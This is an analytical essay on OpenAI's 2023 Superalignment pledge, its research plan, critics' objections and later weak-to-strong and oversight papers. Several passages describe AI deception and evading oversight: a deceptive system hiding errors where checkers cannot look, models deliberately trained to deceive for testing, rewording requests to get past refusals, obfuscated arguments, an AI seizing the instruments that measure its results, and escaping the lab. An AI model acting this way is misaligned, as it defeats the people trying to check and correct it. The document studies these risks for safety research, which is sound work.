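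It is hard to know whether the critic reports everything it could. Comparing it with human experts is expensive, and experts can be wrong. OpenAI had also tried giving AI help to people who couldn't program, but those people did not know what to ask. Leike preferred to plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work and see whether a person with AI help could find it. This works even on very hard tasks, because the researchers know which version they made worse.

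Researchers can also use the planted flaws to measure what Leike called the discriminator-critique gap. They train one copy of a model to tell flawed programs from sound ones, and ask another copy to describe any flaws in words. Suppose the first copy flags 90 of 100 flawed programs, while the second describes the flaw in only 60. Leaving false alarms aside, the model can detect 30 flaws that it doesn't report. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring even if the programmer were another copy of the same model, because the critic should be able to recognise any flaw the programmer planted and would probably report it.

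This depends on training being able to draw out whatever the model can detect. Leike gave Filan a rough calculation to suggest that it can. If a single neuron in the network signalled whether a program is bad, each labelled example would rule out about half of the remaining neurons by chance, so finding it among a million candidates would take only about 20 examples (the base-2 logarithm of a million). Real networks spread information over many neurons, as Leike said, so the number is only an illustration.

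**Generalization** concerns tasks that people can't supervise even with help. A model penalized in training for every bug that people find might learn to avoid all bugs, or only the bugs that people find. Both rules fit the training data, and they produce different behavior only where nobody can check. OpenAI wanted to predict and influence which rule a model would learn.

Leike described two experiments for this. In the first, researchers treat the questions that a small model answers correctly as easy and the rest as hard, train a large model on only the easy ones, and test it on the hard ones. In the second, the small model labels all the questions, mistakes included, and researchers measure how far a large model trained on those labels outperforms the small one. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for a system smarter than they are. OpenAI published an experiment of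 the second type in December 2023, with a model at the level of GPT-2 supervising GPT-4. A weak supervisor may reject a correct answer that is too hard for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023), so the researchers trained GPT-4 to be more confident, even when it disagreed with its supervisor.

Validation included an automated search for bad behaviour. People had already found that they could get GPT-4 to do forbidden things by rewording their requests. An automated search could have one model write thousands of reworded requests, such as a question about how to commit a crime presented as a scene in a play, and another pick out the answers that should have been refusals.

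**Automated interpretability** was the equivalent search inside the model. In early 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 examine what activated each neuron in GPT-2, write a short explanation in plain English, and then score the explanation. Leike said most of the explanations weren't very good, since most neurons don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, but he liked that the method could cover every neuron.

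An explanation can also be subtly wrong. OpenAI had found a neuron that became active on text about Canada. To show that it tracks Canada, researchers would have to write new passages about Canada and about similar subjects, and check that it responds only to those about Canada. Leike said he would be impressed if interpretability revealed something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4, because reward models shape so much of a system's training. He also thought the team might solve alignment without interpretability, and that interpretability alone would not solve it.

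In **adversarial testing**, the team would deliberately train a model to deceive people and see whether the other techniques caught it. For safety, the model's secret goal would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, because it might become good at it.

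Besides checking whether the tests caught the model, the team could measure how much help the model needed from its trainers to lie consistently enough to pass. If it needed a lot, a model that became deceptive by accident would be less likely to pass. But an accidentally deceptive model might hide its deception differently from one trained to deceive, which weakens this evidence.

### Why four years

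One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether Leike had picked four years because he expected AGI by then. Leike replied that nobody knows how much time there is, and called four years a "middle ground" between that uncertainty and the team's ambition. In a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), he wrote that he would rather have alignment "solved too soon". Mowshowitz liked the attitude, and thought that even if the work took six years, it might have taken seven without the four-year goal.

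Filan got a more detailed answer by asking where the team should be after two years. Working backwards, Leike said the team should have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. By mid-2025, it should have a good idea of which techniques would align that researcher, and most of the remaining work should be engineering. That left about two years to solve the research problems.

Leike divided his schedule into pieces, as NASA had done for the Moon landing. NASA's engineers could estimate their pieces, but Leike's first two years had to include discoveries, and he didn't estimate how long any particular one would take. In the announcement, OpenAI based its optimism on ideas that had shown promise in early experiments, better ways to measure progress, and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to think the problem is solvable, but not that solving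 it would take four years rather than eight.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI left its method open, as one would expect with a dated goal. It wrote that its research priorities would change substantially and that it would probably add new areas. But it also published no interim milestones, named no outside judge and set no rule for what would happen if the team missed the date.

Leike gave his dates for 2025 and 2026 in an interview. It would be hard to tell whether the team had met them, since having a good idea of the right techniques is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI said only that it planned to share more of its roadmap later.

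Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, asked how Leike would tell if the team was failing or moving too slowly. According to AIwire, Leike answered that the team could measure progress on individual parts of the roadmap, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. He did not say what result on any of these would count as failing.

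He was clearer that an outside judge was needed because, as he told Filan, it is easy to convince yourself of what you have an incentive to believe. The announcement did not say who the judge would be or promise them access to OpenAI's models.

Leike expected the project to take longer if AI was still too weak in 2027 to do useful alignment research, but OpenAI did not write down this exception. A missed deadline could therefore mean either that the team had failed or that AI was not yet capable enough to do the research.

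Leike said that if capable models arrived before the alignment work was ready, the team might tell the public and then look for more time or change its approach. In a footnote, OpenAI said it hoped that even if it lacked a very high level of confidence in its solutions, its findings would at least help it and others "plan appropriately". The announcement did not commit OpenAI to delaying a more capable model in the meantime.

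## The objections of 2023 and the replies

Many who criticised OpenAI's plan in 2023 were glad it existed. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that a fifth of OpenAI's secured compute was far more than anyone had expected. He was especially pleased that OpenAI expected to revise its approach, because he thought people whose first plan cannot work still have a chance if they notice and change course. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who wanted OpenAI to stop, wrote that it was doing more than any competitor and had exposed itself to accusations of failure by setting a public standard. Alex Lawsen defended the plan itself, writing that it looked close to ideal for a short blog post and that OpenAI had admitted its initial research areas would not be enough.

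### Trusting an AI to work on alignment

Mowshowitz's main objection was that the plan seemed circular. A system that does alignment research as well as a person must know a great deal about the world, so it would probably be an AGI. Nobody can trust its research unless somebody already knows how to align an AGI, and in that case much of the problem is solved before the system starts work. Filan raised this last point with Leike, asking what would be left for the automated researcher to do.

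Leike replied that people had to align only the first system in the chain, which would be about as smart as they are. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, he compared the plan to the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. Writing a modern compiler entirely in machine code would be insane, but programmers can write a minimal one that way and use it to compile a better one written mostly in the new language.

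The compiler example shows that the plan isn't logically circular. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the worry is that an automated researcher might try to mislead its users, which a compiler doesn't do.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told Reuters that people must solve alignment before they build human-level AI, or they won't be able to control it. Leike answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a roughly human-level system need only be aligned enough to do alignment research. Leahy, who had been scathing about the plan, called that "a sensible point", but then questioned how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level "and no more".

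Mowshowitz had the same doubt. He thought a system below human level would be of little use, and he feared that OpenAI might not notice when it had built one too capable to align. Leike pointed out that language models were moving through the human range fairly slowly. GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others at many tasks, so he expected a period of unspecified length in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were aligned well enough.

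Wiblin asked whether a model might learn to escape the laboratory or invent biological weapons before it could do much for alignment. Leike was optimistic that the useful abilities would come first, but he agreed that nobody knew the order and said researchers had to measure both. He also hoped to avoid training a system to pursue long-term goals. When Filan objected that even choosing the next experiment means keeping the four-year goal in mind, Leike said researchers could put the goal in the model's instructions and have people rate each suggestion as it came. The model would then never be trained on whether a project succeeded years later.

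Mowshowitz compared the chain of systems to a game of telephone, in which a message gets more garbled each time it is passed on. As an illustration, if each generation had a 5% chance of passing on an unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Leike denied that the generations had to depend on one another in this way. If a model suggests an improvement to RLHF, people can examine the idea and use it to train a new model from scratch, which need not inherit the old model's flaws. This is a good reply as long as people can tell whether the idea is sound, so much of the circularity objection depends on how well people can check research.

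### Checking research and producing it

Leike thought that checking research was easier than producing it. He gave everyday examples, such as choosing a good smartphone, which takes far less skill than making one, and examples from computer science. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. He did not claim that checking research was easy, and he told Wiblin that fake research had sometimes survived for decades.

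The multiplication example works well because everyone agrees on which answers are right. Mowshowitz pointed out that many things are easier to make than to judge. Building Twitter may be easier than working out what it does to society. In chess, judging who stands better in a difficult position takes nearly the same skill as playing well. Leike accepted the point about chess positions, but replied that it is very easy to see who has won a finished game.

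Some claims in alignment research can be tested now. For example, a team can predict that a method will catch more planted bugs and then count them. But a claim that a method will keep working on a superintelligence cannot be tested until somebody builds one, and by then a wrong answer could be disastrous, so people have to judge the claim before they know the result.

Leike had also argued in an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that reviewing a paper takes far less time than doing the research. Mowshowitz thought this compared the wrong things, because scientists spend most of their time carrying out the research and writing it up. Painting a house might take twenty hours and judging its colour twenty seconds, but that doesn't make the colour easier to judge than to choose. The essay put reviewers' agreement on whether to accept a paper at 77%. When two reviewers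 disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of the verdicts were wrong even if every agreed verdict was right. Mowshowitz rounded this up to at least one in eight.

His best argument was that a deceptive system can choose where to make its mistakes. Suppose that people can easily check 990 of 1,000 research results and can hardly check the other ten. They will catch nearly all errors that fall at random, but a deceptive system will put its errors in those ten. So even if checking research is easier on average than producing it, checking can still fail against the systems it is meant to catch.

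Leike knew of cases like this. People have to judge code that might contain a hidden attack before they run it and see what it does, and he called it an open question how much easier checking is in that situation. Another case is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an AI gives an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, even if they suspect there is one. Leike said there had never been good reason to think that debate and similar methods would scale indefinitely, but he expected them to scale far enough for an automated researcher of roughly human level.

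Paul Christiano, who had developed RLHF with Leike and Amodei, saw a problem both with judging an AI's proposals and with judging its results. If people judge proposals before the AI acts, they will reject good ideas that they don't understand, which makes the AI less useful. If they judge only the results, they reward whatever makes the results look good, including taking control of the instruments that measure them. Christiano still thought it "very plausible" that people could get a huge amount of research out of AI before a takeover became a serious risk. Mowshowitz found that very hard to imagine, though not impossible.

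Filan worried that training AI critics, which are supposed to make people better at checking, might produce critics whose objections merely sound good. People who worked with such a critic would get better at finding plausible-sounding objections, and would train the next critic on those. Leike called this "a really important, valid concern". He proposed to test for the problem with planted flaws, after people had confirmed that each flaw made the work worse.

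So Leike's claim holds for experiments with a clear result, which may be a large part of alignment research. It is weakest for judging whether a method will work on systems much smarter than any yet tested, and for judging work by a system that may be trying to deceive. The plan needs people, or AI they already have reason to trust, to make both judgments.

### Putting a date on a discovery

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that nobody can just solve the alignment problem, "let alone do it in 4 years". He argued that engineers never solved the safety of turbojets or cars once and for all, but kept refining it. John Trent, another commenter, granted that Sutskever's team might be among the most capable people on Earth for the job, but saw no reason to think in advance that the problem was solvable in the near term.

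Leike explained the date by saying that powerful systems might arrive soon. That is a reason to seek a solution within four years, but it doesn't show that one can be found that quickly. Doctors whose patient has a year to live have every reason to look for a cure within the year, but the disease is no easier to cure. The four years made more sense as a target than as a forecast, since a team that might have only four years has to choose work that could succeed in that time.

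LeCun's objection applies more to the word "solve" than to the plan, which also relies on gradual refinement from one model to the next. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra agreed with him that there is no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. But she was glad that people were planning ahead, because AI might advance too fast for anyone to take the problem step by step. Engineers could improve turbojets after crashes, but that method works poorly if the first failure might leave no chance to try again.

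Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher who described Sutskever's way of working as "relentless optimism", also defended the date. He wrote that Trent was probably right, but that it is better to believe wrongly that the problem can be solved in four years than not to try, because doing hard things requires irrationality. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he had started several companies knowing that each would probably fail. A team can work towards 2027 in the same way, but it then has to state the odds so that nobody else plans on its success.

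In July 2023 Leike told Filan that he put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, but he gave no odds for the date. He said that the deadline could make it a much harder question. A play-money prediction market put the chance of meeting the four-year goal at 15%. Together, the two figures imply that if the plan works at all, it has about an 18% chance of working on time (15/85). But the figures came from different people, and the market went by the team's own verdict, so its 15% included the chance that the team would wrongly claim success. Mowshowitz bet against success, and called this partly a bet on the team because he trusted it not to fool itself.

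Leike's confidence had risen for several reasons. He had once thought RLHF probably wouldn't work well in the time his group had, but it worked far better than he had hoped. Language models had also turned out to know a great deal about what people value, which an AI trained only on games would have had to learn from scratch. Christiano wasn't persuaded. He wrote that Leike's list counted successes he would have expected anyway and left out what had not worked yet. Wiblin added that a model might know exactly what people want without caring about it. Leike agreed that getting models to care was the main question and said his team was trying to answer it. His reasons are good evidence that a first step was easier than he had feared, but that seems too little to justify 85% confidence.

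### Persuading a divided field

OpenAI's test of success was to convince the machine learning and safety community, but an exchange between Leahy and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, showed how much its members disagreed. Leahy wrote that almost every alignment researcher he knew outside OpenAI and Anthropic saw obvious flaws in the plan. Ngo replied that alignment researchers disagreed widely about the danger, and that most people in machine learning didn't expect misalignment to be a problem at all. Mowshowitz doubted that last claim and cited a survey in which only 4% said it was not a real problem and 58% called it very important or one of the most important.

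Persuading a community is a poor test of a solution when its members start from such different views. People who never expected a problem might accept a weak solution, while Leahy, who called his own starting view of such plans "hyper negative", might reject a good one. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by getting both sides to agree on specific experiments before anyone knew the results.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, would have been somewhat reassured if OpenAI had admitted that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether it had succeeded. Leike was franker in interviews, where he described measuring alignment as his main worry. He told Wiblin that his team would publish its results, ask others what they thought, and draw on several independent kinds of evidence, including interpretability and its tests with deliberately deceptive models.

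Mowshowitz answered that a team learns little from catching deceptions it planted, because the dangerous ones are those it didn't think of. He also feared that interpretability checks would become less reliable with use, as developers kept changing a model until it passed.

Leike replied that this depends on how often they try. If they submit one model a week and hear only whether it passed, they learn at most one bit of information a week about how the check works. This limit is useful, but it doesn't make repeated tries safe. If a check wrongly passes a bad model one time in ten and the tries are independent, developers who submit ten bad models have a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Leike's better suggestion was to find out why a model failed and fix the cause.

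None of these replies specified a result that would settle the matter, so the objection to the test holds against the pledge as OpenAI wrote it, although it isn't an argument against the research.

### Pausing instead

Shapira stated his conclusion in the headline of his July 2023 opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The argument for pausing could start from OpenAI's announcement, in which the company admitted that nobody had a way to control a potentially superintelligent AI and that such an AI might cause human extinction. A company that believes both and keeps building more capable models is betting that its safety team will find a way to control superintelligent AI before the company builds it.

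The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed testing OpenAI's sincerity by asking it to bind itself to abandon work on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. Without that promise, he said, its talk of safety was "just vacuous PR". Shapira called such a commitment the obvious sane step for anyone who recognised the problem.

Leike doubted that a pause by OpenAI alone would achieve much. Its competitors could carry on, and if the leading laboratories all agreed to stop, new companies could take their place while better chips made large models cheaper to train. He would welcome more time but wanted alignment to succeed even without it. He also repeated that others would automate machine learning research whatever his team did. Mowshowitz found this an odd reason for optimism, since it meant the tools for making AI safer would also bring the danger sooner.

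Leike's answer has some force. If OpenAI had stopped in 2023, the world might have had the same race with one fewer safety team. But while this replies to Shapira's demand for a pause, it doesn't fully answer Miller's, which would have let OpenAI keep working for four years. OpenAI could even have made its promise conditional on other laboratories making the same one.

Leike told Wiblin that if AI became very powerful before alignment was ready, that would be the time to bring all the laboratories together, put more resources into alignment and slow down work on capabilities. So he and Shapira disagreed more about when a company should stop, and whether it should promise to in advance, than about whether it should ever stop.

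Mowshowitz would have liked a binding promise but worried that a company required to stop unless it had solved alignment would have a strong reason to decide the problem was solved. He thought OpenAI's pledge already implied restraint, because a company with a team for aligning superintelligence would presumably not build superintelligence while that team said it wasn't ready.

Habryka argued that companies need to steer their models better in order to sell them, so money spent on alignment is weak evidence of concern about extinction. He offered to bet that the team's work would look useful to the business almost immediately, and that OpenAI would limit the team to such work. Leike replied that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful to the business, but that most of it, including interpretability and generalization, probably would not. Habryka said he was glad of the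 intention but did not yet trust OpenAI enough to take Leike at his word.

Wiblin asked Leike what would happen if his team thought a model too dangerous and the rest of OpenAI, perhaps for commercial reasons, did not listen. Leike said the decision wouldn't be his. OpenAI reviewed its models for safety before releasing them, and its nonprofit board had the last say and could refuse a release that would make money. He also wanted governments involved, perhaps through an international agency like the one for atomic energy, but no such agency existed for AI in 2023.

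## The people, money and research the pledge brought in

In July 2023 OpenAI asked machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to help it meet its deadline. It was recruiting for a team that lasted ten months. In that time the team hired some people, kept others, helped give away $10 million and published one widely followed paper. More of its research came out after OpenAI dissolved the team.

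### Who joined and who stayed

OpenAI staffed the team largely with existing employees, some from the old alignment team and some from elsewhere in the company. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. It had about 25 when it ended in May 2024. A net gain of about five does not suggest heavy recruitment, although more people may have joined if others had left.

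*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, had a mix of authors from within OpenAI and newcomers from universities. At least four of the twelve (Leo Gao, Jeff Wu, Leike and Sutskever) had also worked on a study OpenAI published before the pledge, in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2. Collin Burns, the first author, came from a university but had already done alignment research, including a method for finding out what a language model knows without relying on its answers. Pavel Izmailov, who had researched neural network generalization at New York University, was closer to the kind of researcher OpenAI had called on to join.

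The pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool," Leike later told the New Yorker, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI had reason to worry about losing safety researchers. In 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues had left after clashes with Altman and founded Anthropic, which gave safety researchers who lost faith in OpenAI an obvious place to go. According to the same article, executives had earlier dropped a plan to make governments compete to fund the company after several employees talked about quitting.

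Leike was well placed to know why his team stayed, but he also had a grievance by the time he said this. Fortune reported that the team never got most of its promised compute, and that he and Sutskever both left in May 2024.

His remark is also the only evidence of its kind, and no figures support it. Suppose ten researchers were thinking of leaving in July 2023 and eight of them were still there a year later. If seven would have stayed anyway, the pledge kept one person. Resignation figures from before and after the announcement would help settle this, as would the same figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were competing for the same researchers. Even then, ChatGPT could have changed the figures without any pledge, because it had made both OpenAI and worries about AI much more prominent only a few months earlier.

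The effect of the date is even harder to isolate, because recruits also got a famous co-leader, access to the newest models and the promise of a fifth of the company's secured compute. A researcher choosing between laboratories might well care more about the compute, which limits what experiments they can run, than about whether the target was 2027 or 2030.

### Ten million dollars for outsiders

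On 14 December 2023 OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for outside technical research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The deadline was 18 February 2024, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post by the team member Leopold Aschenbrenner.

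The announcement does not specify how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI and how much from Schmidt. According to an unconfirmed claim at the time, at least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy, which would mean OpenAI contributed $5 million or less. The New Yorker estimated that the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars. By that estimate, the entire grant programme was worth about 1% of what OpenAI had pledged to its own team.

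Part of the money was originally meant for prizes. A few days before the launch, Burns (2023), in a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, told researchers to expect $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI moved the prize money into the grants. Altman had made a similar choice on a much larger scale that spring, when he dropped the idea of a prize for solving alignment and set up a team instead.

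Grants suit newcomers better than prizes do, because someone who has never worked on alignment can't easily spend a year on it in the hope of winning a prize. But a grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and the announcement included no target for the funded research and no commitment to report the results.

This makes it hard to say what the $10 million achieved. Researchers have published many papers on weak-to-strong generalization since 2023, but the money wasn't the only reason to work on it. Burns told his audience that it needed little compute and was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew. OpenAI also released its code. Academics could start right away without a grant, so counting later papers would greatly overstate the money's effect.

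### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment Leike had described in the summer, using a small model to represent people and a large one to represent a superintelligence.

Burns said in his talk that he had conflicting intuitions about what would happen. Training rewards the large model for matching the small one's labels, so it might copy the small model's mistakes and perform no better. But the large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It may only need labels that indicate what the task is, and labels with mistakes can still do that. Similarly, a fluent French speaker who sees how a beginner has sorted sentences into polite and rude will soon recognize the distinction, and will then sort new sentences better than the beginner.

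For a typical task, the researchers first fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on that task) on half of the data, using the correct answers. They then had this model, the weak supervisor, label the other half. Next they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and used its score, which they called the strong ceiling, to estimate the best the large model could do.

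All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, so "GPT-2-level" in the paper means a small relative of GPT-4, not GPT-2 itself. The largest model used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which made it harder to accidentally tune a method to the test.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

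PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student trained on its labels scores 75, and the strong ceiling, which is the student's score when trained on the correct answers, is 80. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 100%.

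The first family of tasks was 22 standard language tests, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50%. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. Even when the weakest supervisors taught much larger students, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap. Larger students recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half. This trend is encouraging if the student is eventually to be a superintelligence.

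The trend was reversed in chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. In some cases the student did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, was the closest to real alignment work because reward models make the same prediction in RLHF. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor wasn't much smaller. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

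### Teaching the student to disagree

The paper's best-known result came from changing how the student learned on the language tests. In ordinary fine-tuning, a student pays a penalty, the loss, when its answer differs from its supervisor's. Burns and colleagues added a second penalty for being unsure of its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no).

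CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a predicted probability moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own predictions count. The researchers raised it from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40% and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 40%. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 100% = 85%, so the student can still answer "yes".

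With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this auxiliary confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, put the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small. It also relied on the researchers knowing that about half of the tests' answers were "yes", which let them set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers were "yes" too.

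The same arithmetic applies when the student is wrong. If the correct answer in the example is "no", the method strengthens the student's mistake and discounts the supervisor, who was leaning toward "no". The method helps when the student is usually right in disagreements with the supervisor, as GPT-4 was on these tests. With a superintelligence that might have bad aims, the supervisor would still be trying to find out whether to trust the student's view.

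A different method, bootstrapping, improved the results on chess, especially for large students. The researchers had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which taught the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. This is a small version of the chain of systems in OpenAI's plan. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on ChatGPT preferences.

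On preferences, letting the student first read the conversations, without any information about which answers people had preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. Stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. No method worked on all three families, and the task most like real alignment work remained the hardest.

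### Where the analogy is weak

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and the real problem, both of which could make their results look too good.

A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included, because it will have learned from so much human writing. GPT-4 had no such practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. In the experiments, larger student models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. If a superhuman model can easily imitate human errors, training on human labels might teach it to give the answers people expect.

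The researchers tested an extreme case in which imitating the supervisor was trivial. They added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's. PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% under ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The supervisor was as accurate as before, and only the ease of copying it had changed. This is the most worrying result in the paper because the real problem may be closer to this case than to the main experiments.

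The other difference is that the large models had already been trained on examples of people doing many of these tasks well. Simple science questions, for instance, were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data in some form. Nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work for a future model to train on, so its abilities may be harder to draw out. A smaller experiment is somewhat reassuring. The researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise newer vision models trained on unlabeled pictures, and still recovered about half of the gap.

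An appendix lists further assumptions. One is that a model fresh from pre-training will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals or be deceiving anyone. If a model already had a reason to mislead its trainers, good performance on their labels would not show that it had learned what they wanted. Another assumption is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.

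The paper also touches on what would show that superalignment had been solved, which OpenAI had left vague in July. It says "we do not claim to have a complete answer", but that more realistic experiments, better methods and a scientific understanding of when those methods work would probably be needed. In his talk, Burns gave a more concrete milestone, which was to align GPT-4 as well as it was already aligned, using only GPT-2 and no people. He was clear that this wouldn't amount to a solution, but an outsider could at least check whether it had been met, and the pledge had included nothing an outsider could check.

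### What later studies found

Several later studies support the idea that the student mainly contributes what it already knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots of language models from different stages of pre-training. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) distinguishes eliciting the student's knowledge from a second possible source of the gain, things that the weak model knows and the strong one doesn't. If the second source matters, a supervisor too similar to its student helps it less.

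Theorists have also found limits. In the mathematical model that Yao and colleagues studied, the student improves at first and then gets stuck at a level set by its supervisor's systematic errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen some students get worse before finishing one pass through the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, fine-tuning on weak labels need not converge on the right answer. These results are about simplified models, but both they and the experiments indicate that systematic mistakes don't average out as random ones do.

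One response is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether a label was correct, then trained the student only on the labels the network rated highest. Across eight tests of general knowledge, students trained this way matched students trained on correct answers on five and beat them on one. On one set of mathematics tests, the weak model solved only about 4% of the problems, but training on its most trusted answers raised a student's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for training on correct answers.

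Somebody must supply correct answers to train the judging network. These can come from easier problems of the same kind, but the network did worse when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task. It could help where people can check easy cases but not hard ones. It is less obviously useful for questions such as whether a research plan is safe, where even easy cases may have no agreed answers.

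The figures from this study also show a weakness in PGR, which counts what the student could do before training as part of the gap recovered. One of the teachers scored 43.1%. Its much larger student scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels and 81.2% after training on correct answers. By OpenAI's formula, the student trained on the teacher's labels recovered (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 83% of the gap. But the untrained student had already recovered 81%, so the weak labels added almost nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the untrained student's score, which gives 12%.

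An audience member at Burns's talk had raised much the same point, asking whether GPT-4 might do better if it ignored the weak supervision. Burns replied that simply asking the model was competitive for the very largest models, though not for smaller ones, and that he expected it to stop working in future. The paper partly supports him, since fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat giving the model a few examples with weak labels. Still, a high PGR can mean either that the supervisor taught the student something useful or that the student hardly needed a supervisor.

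An average also doesn't show where the remaining mistakes are. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the strong model is confidently wrong about exactly the things its weak supervisor can't detect. It suggests using variation in the strong model's confidence as an early warning. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect training to concentrate an automated researcher's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They think generalization and scalable oversight are the leading candidates for training such systems on work that is hard to judge, but that both face new difficulties there.

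Results on small models may not carry over to large ones either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent a week on four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% with a pair of small models. AI agents then reached 97%, but their best method made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic was selling. This is a weak negative result, since Anthropic tried only one method there and used a simple way of scoring it, but it is a reminder that a near-perfect benchmark score doesn't mean the problem is solved.

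### The papers that came out after the team

OpenAI published three more pieces of the team's research in the summer of 2024, after dissolving the team. Each belonged to a different part of the 2023 plan.

In June, Gao and colleagues released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper on interpretability. Single neurons had proved hard to explain, so the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They hoped each feature would mean something to a person. The team produced a list of 16 million features for GPT-4 but could not say what most of them meant.

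The same month, McAleese and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model to criticise code, partly by having people plant bugs for it to find, as Leike had proposed. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to that of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to help people judge work they can't judge unaided.

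*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, followed in July. When the researchers trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions. They therefore trained it against a much smaller model that checked its solutions, asking the larger model sometimes for correct solutions and sometimes for convincing wrong ones. This kept the solutions easier for people to check but made the model somewhat less accurate.

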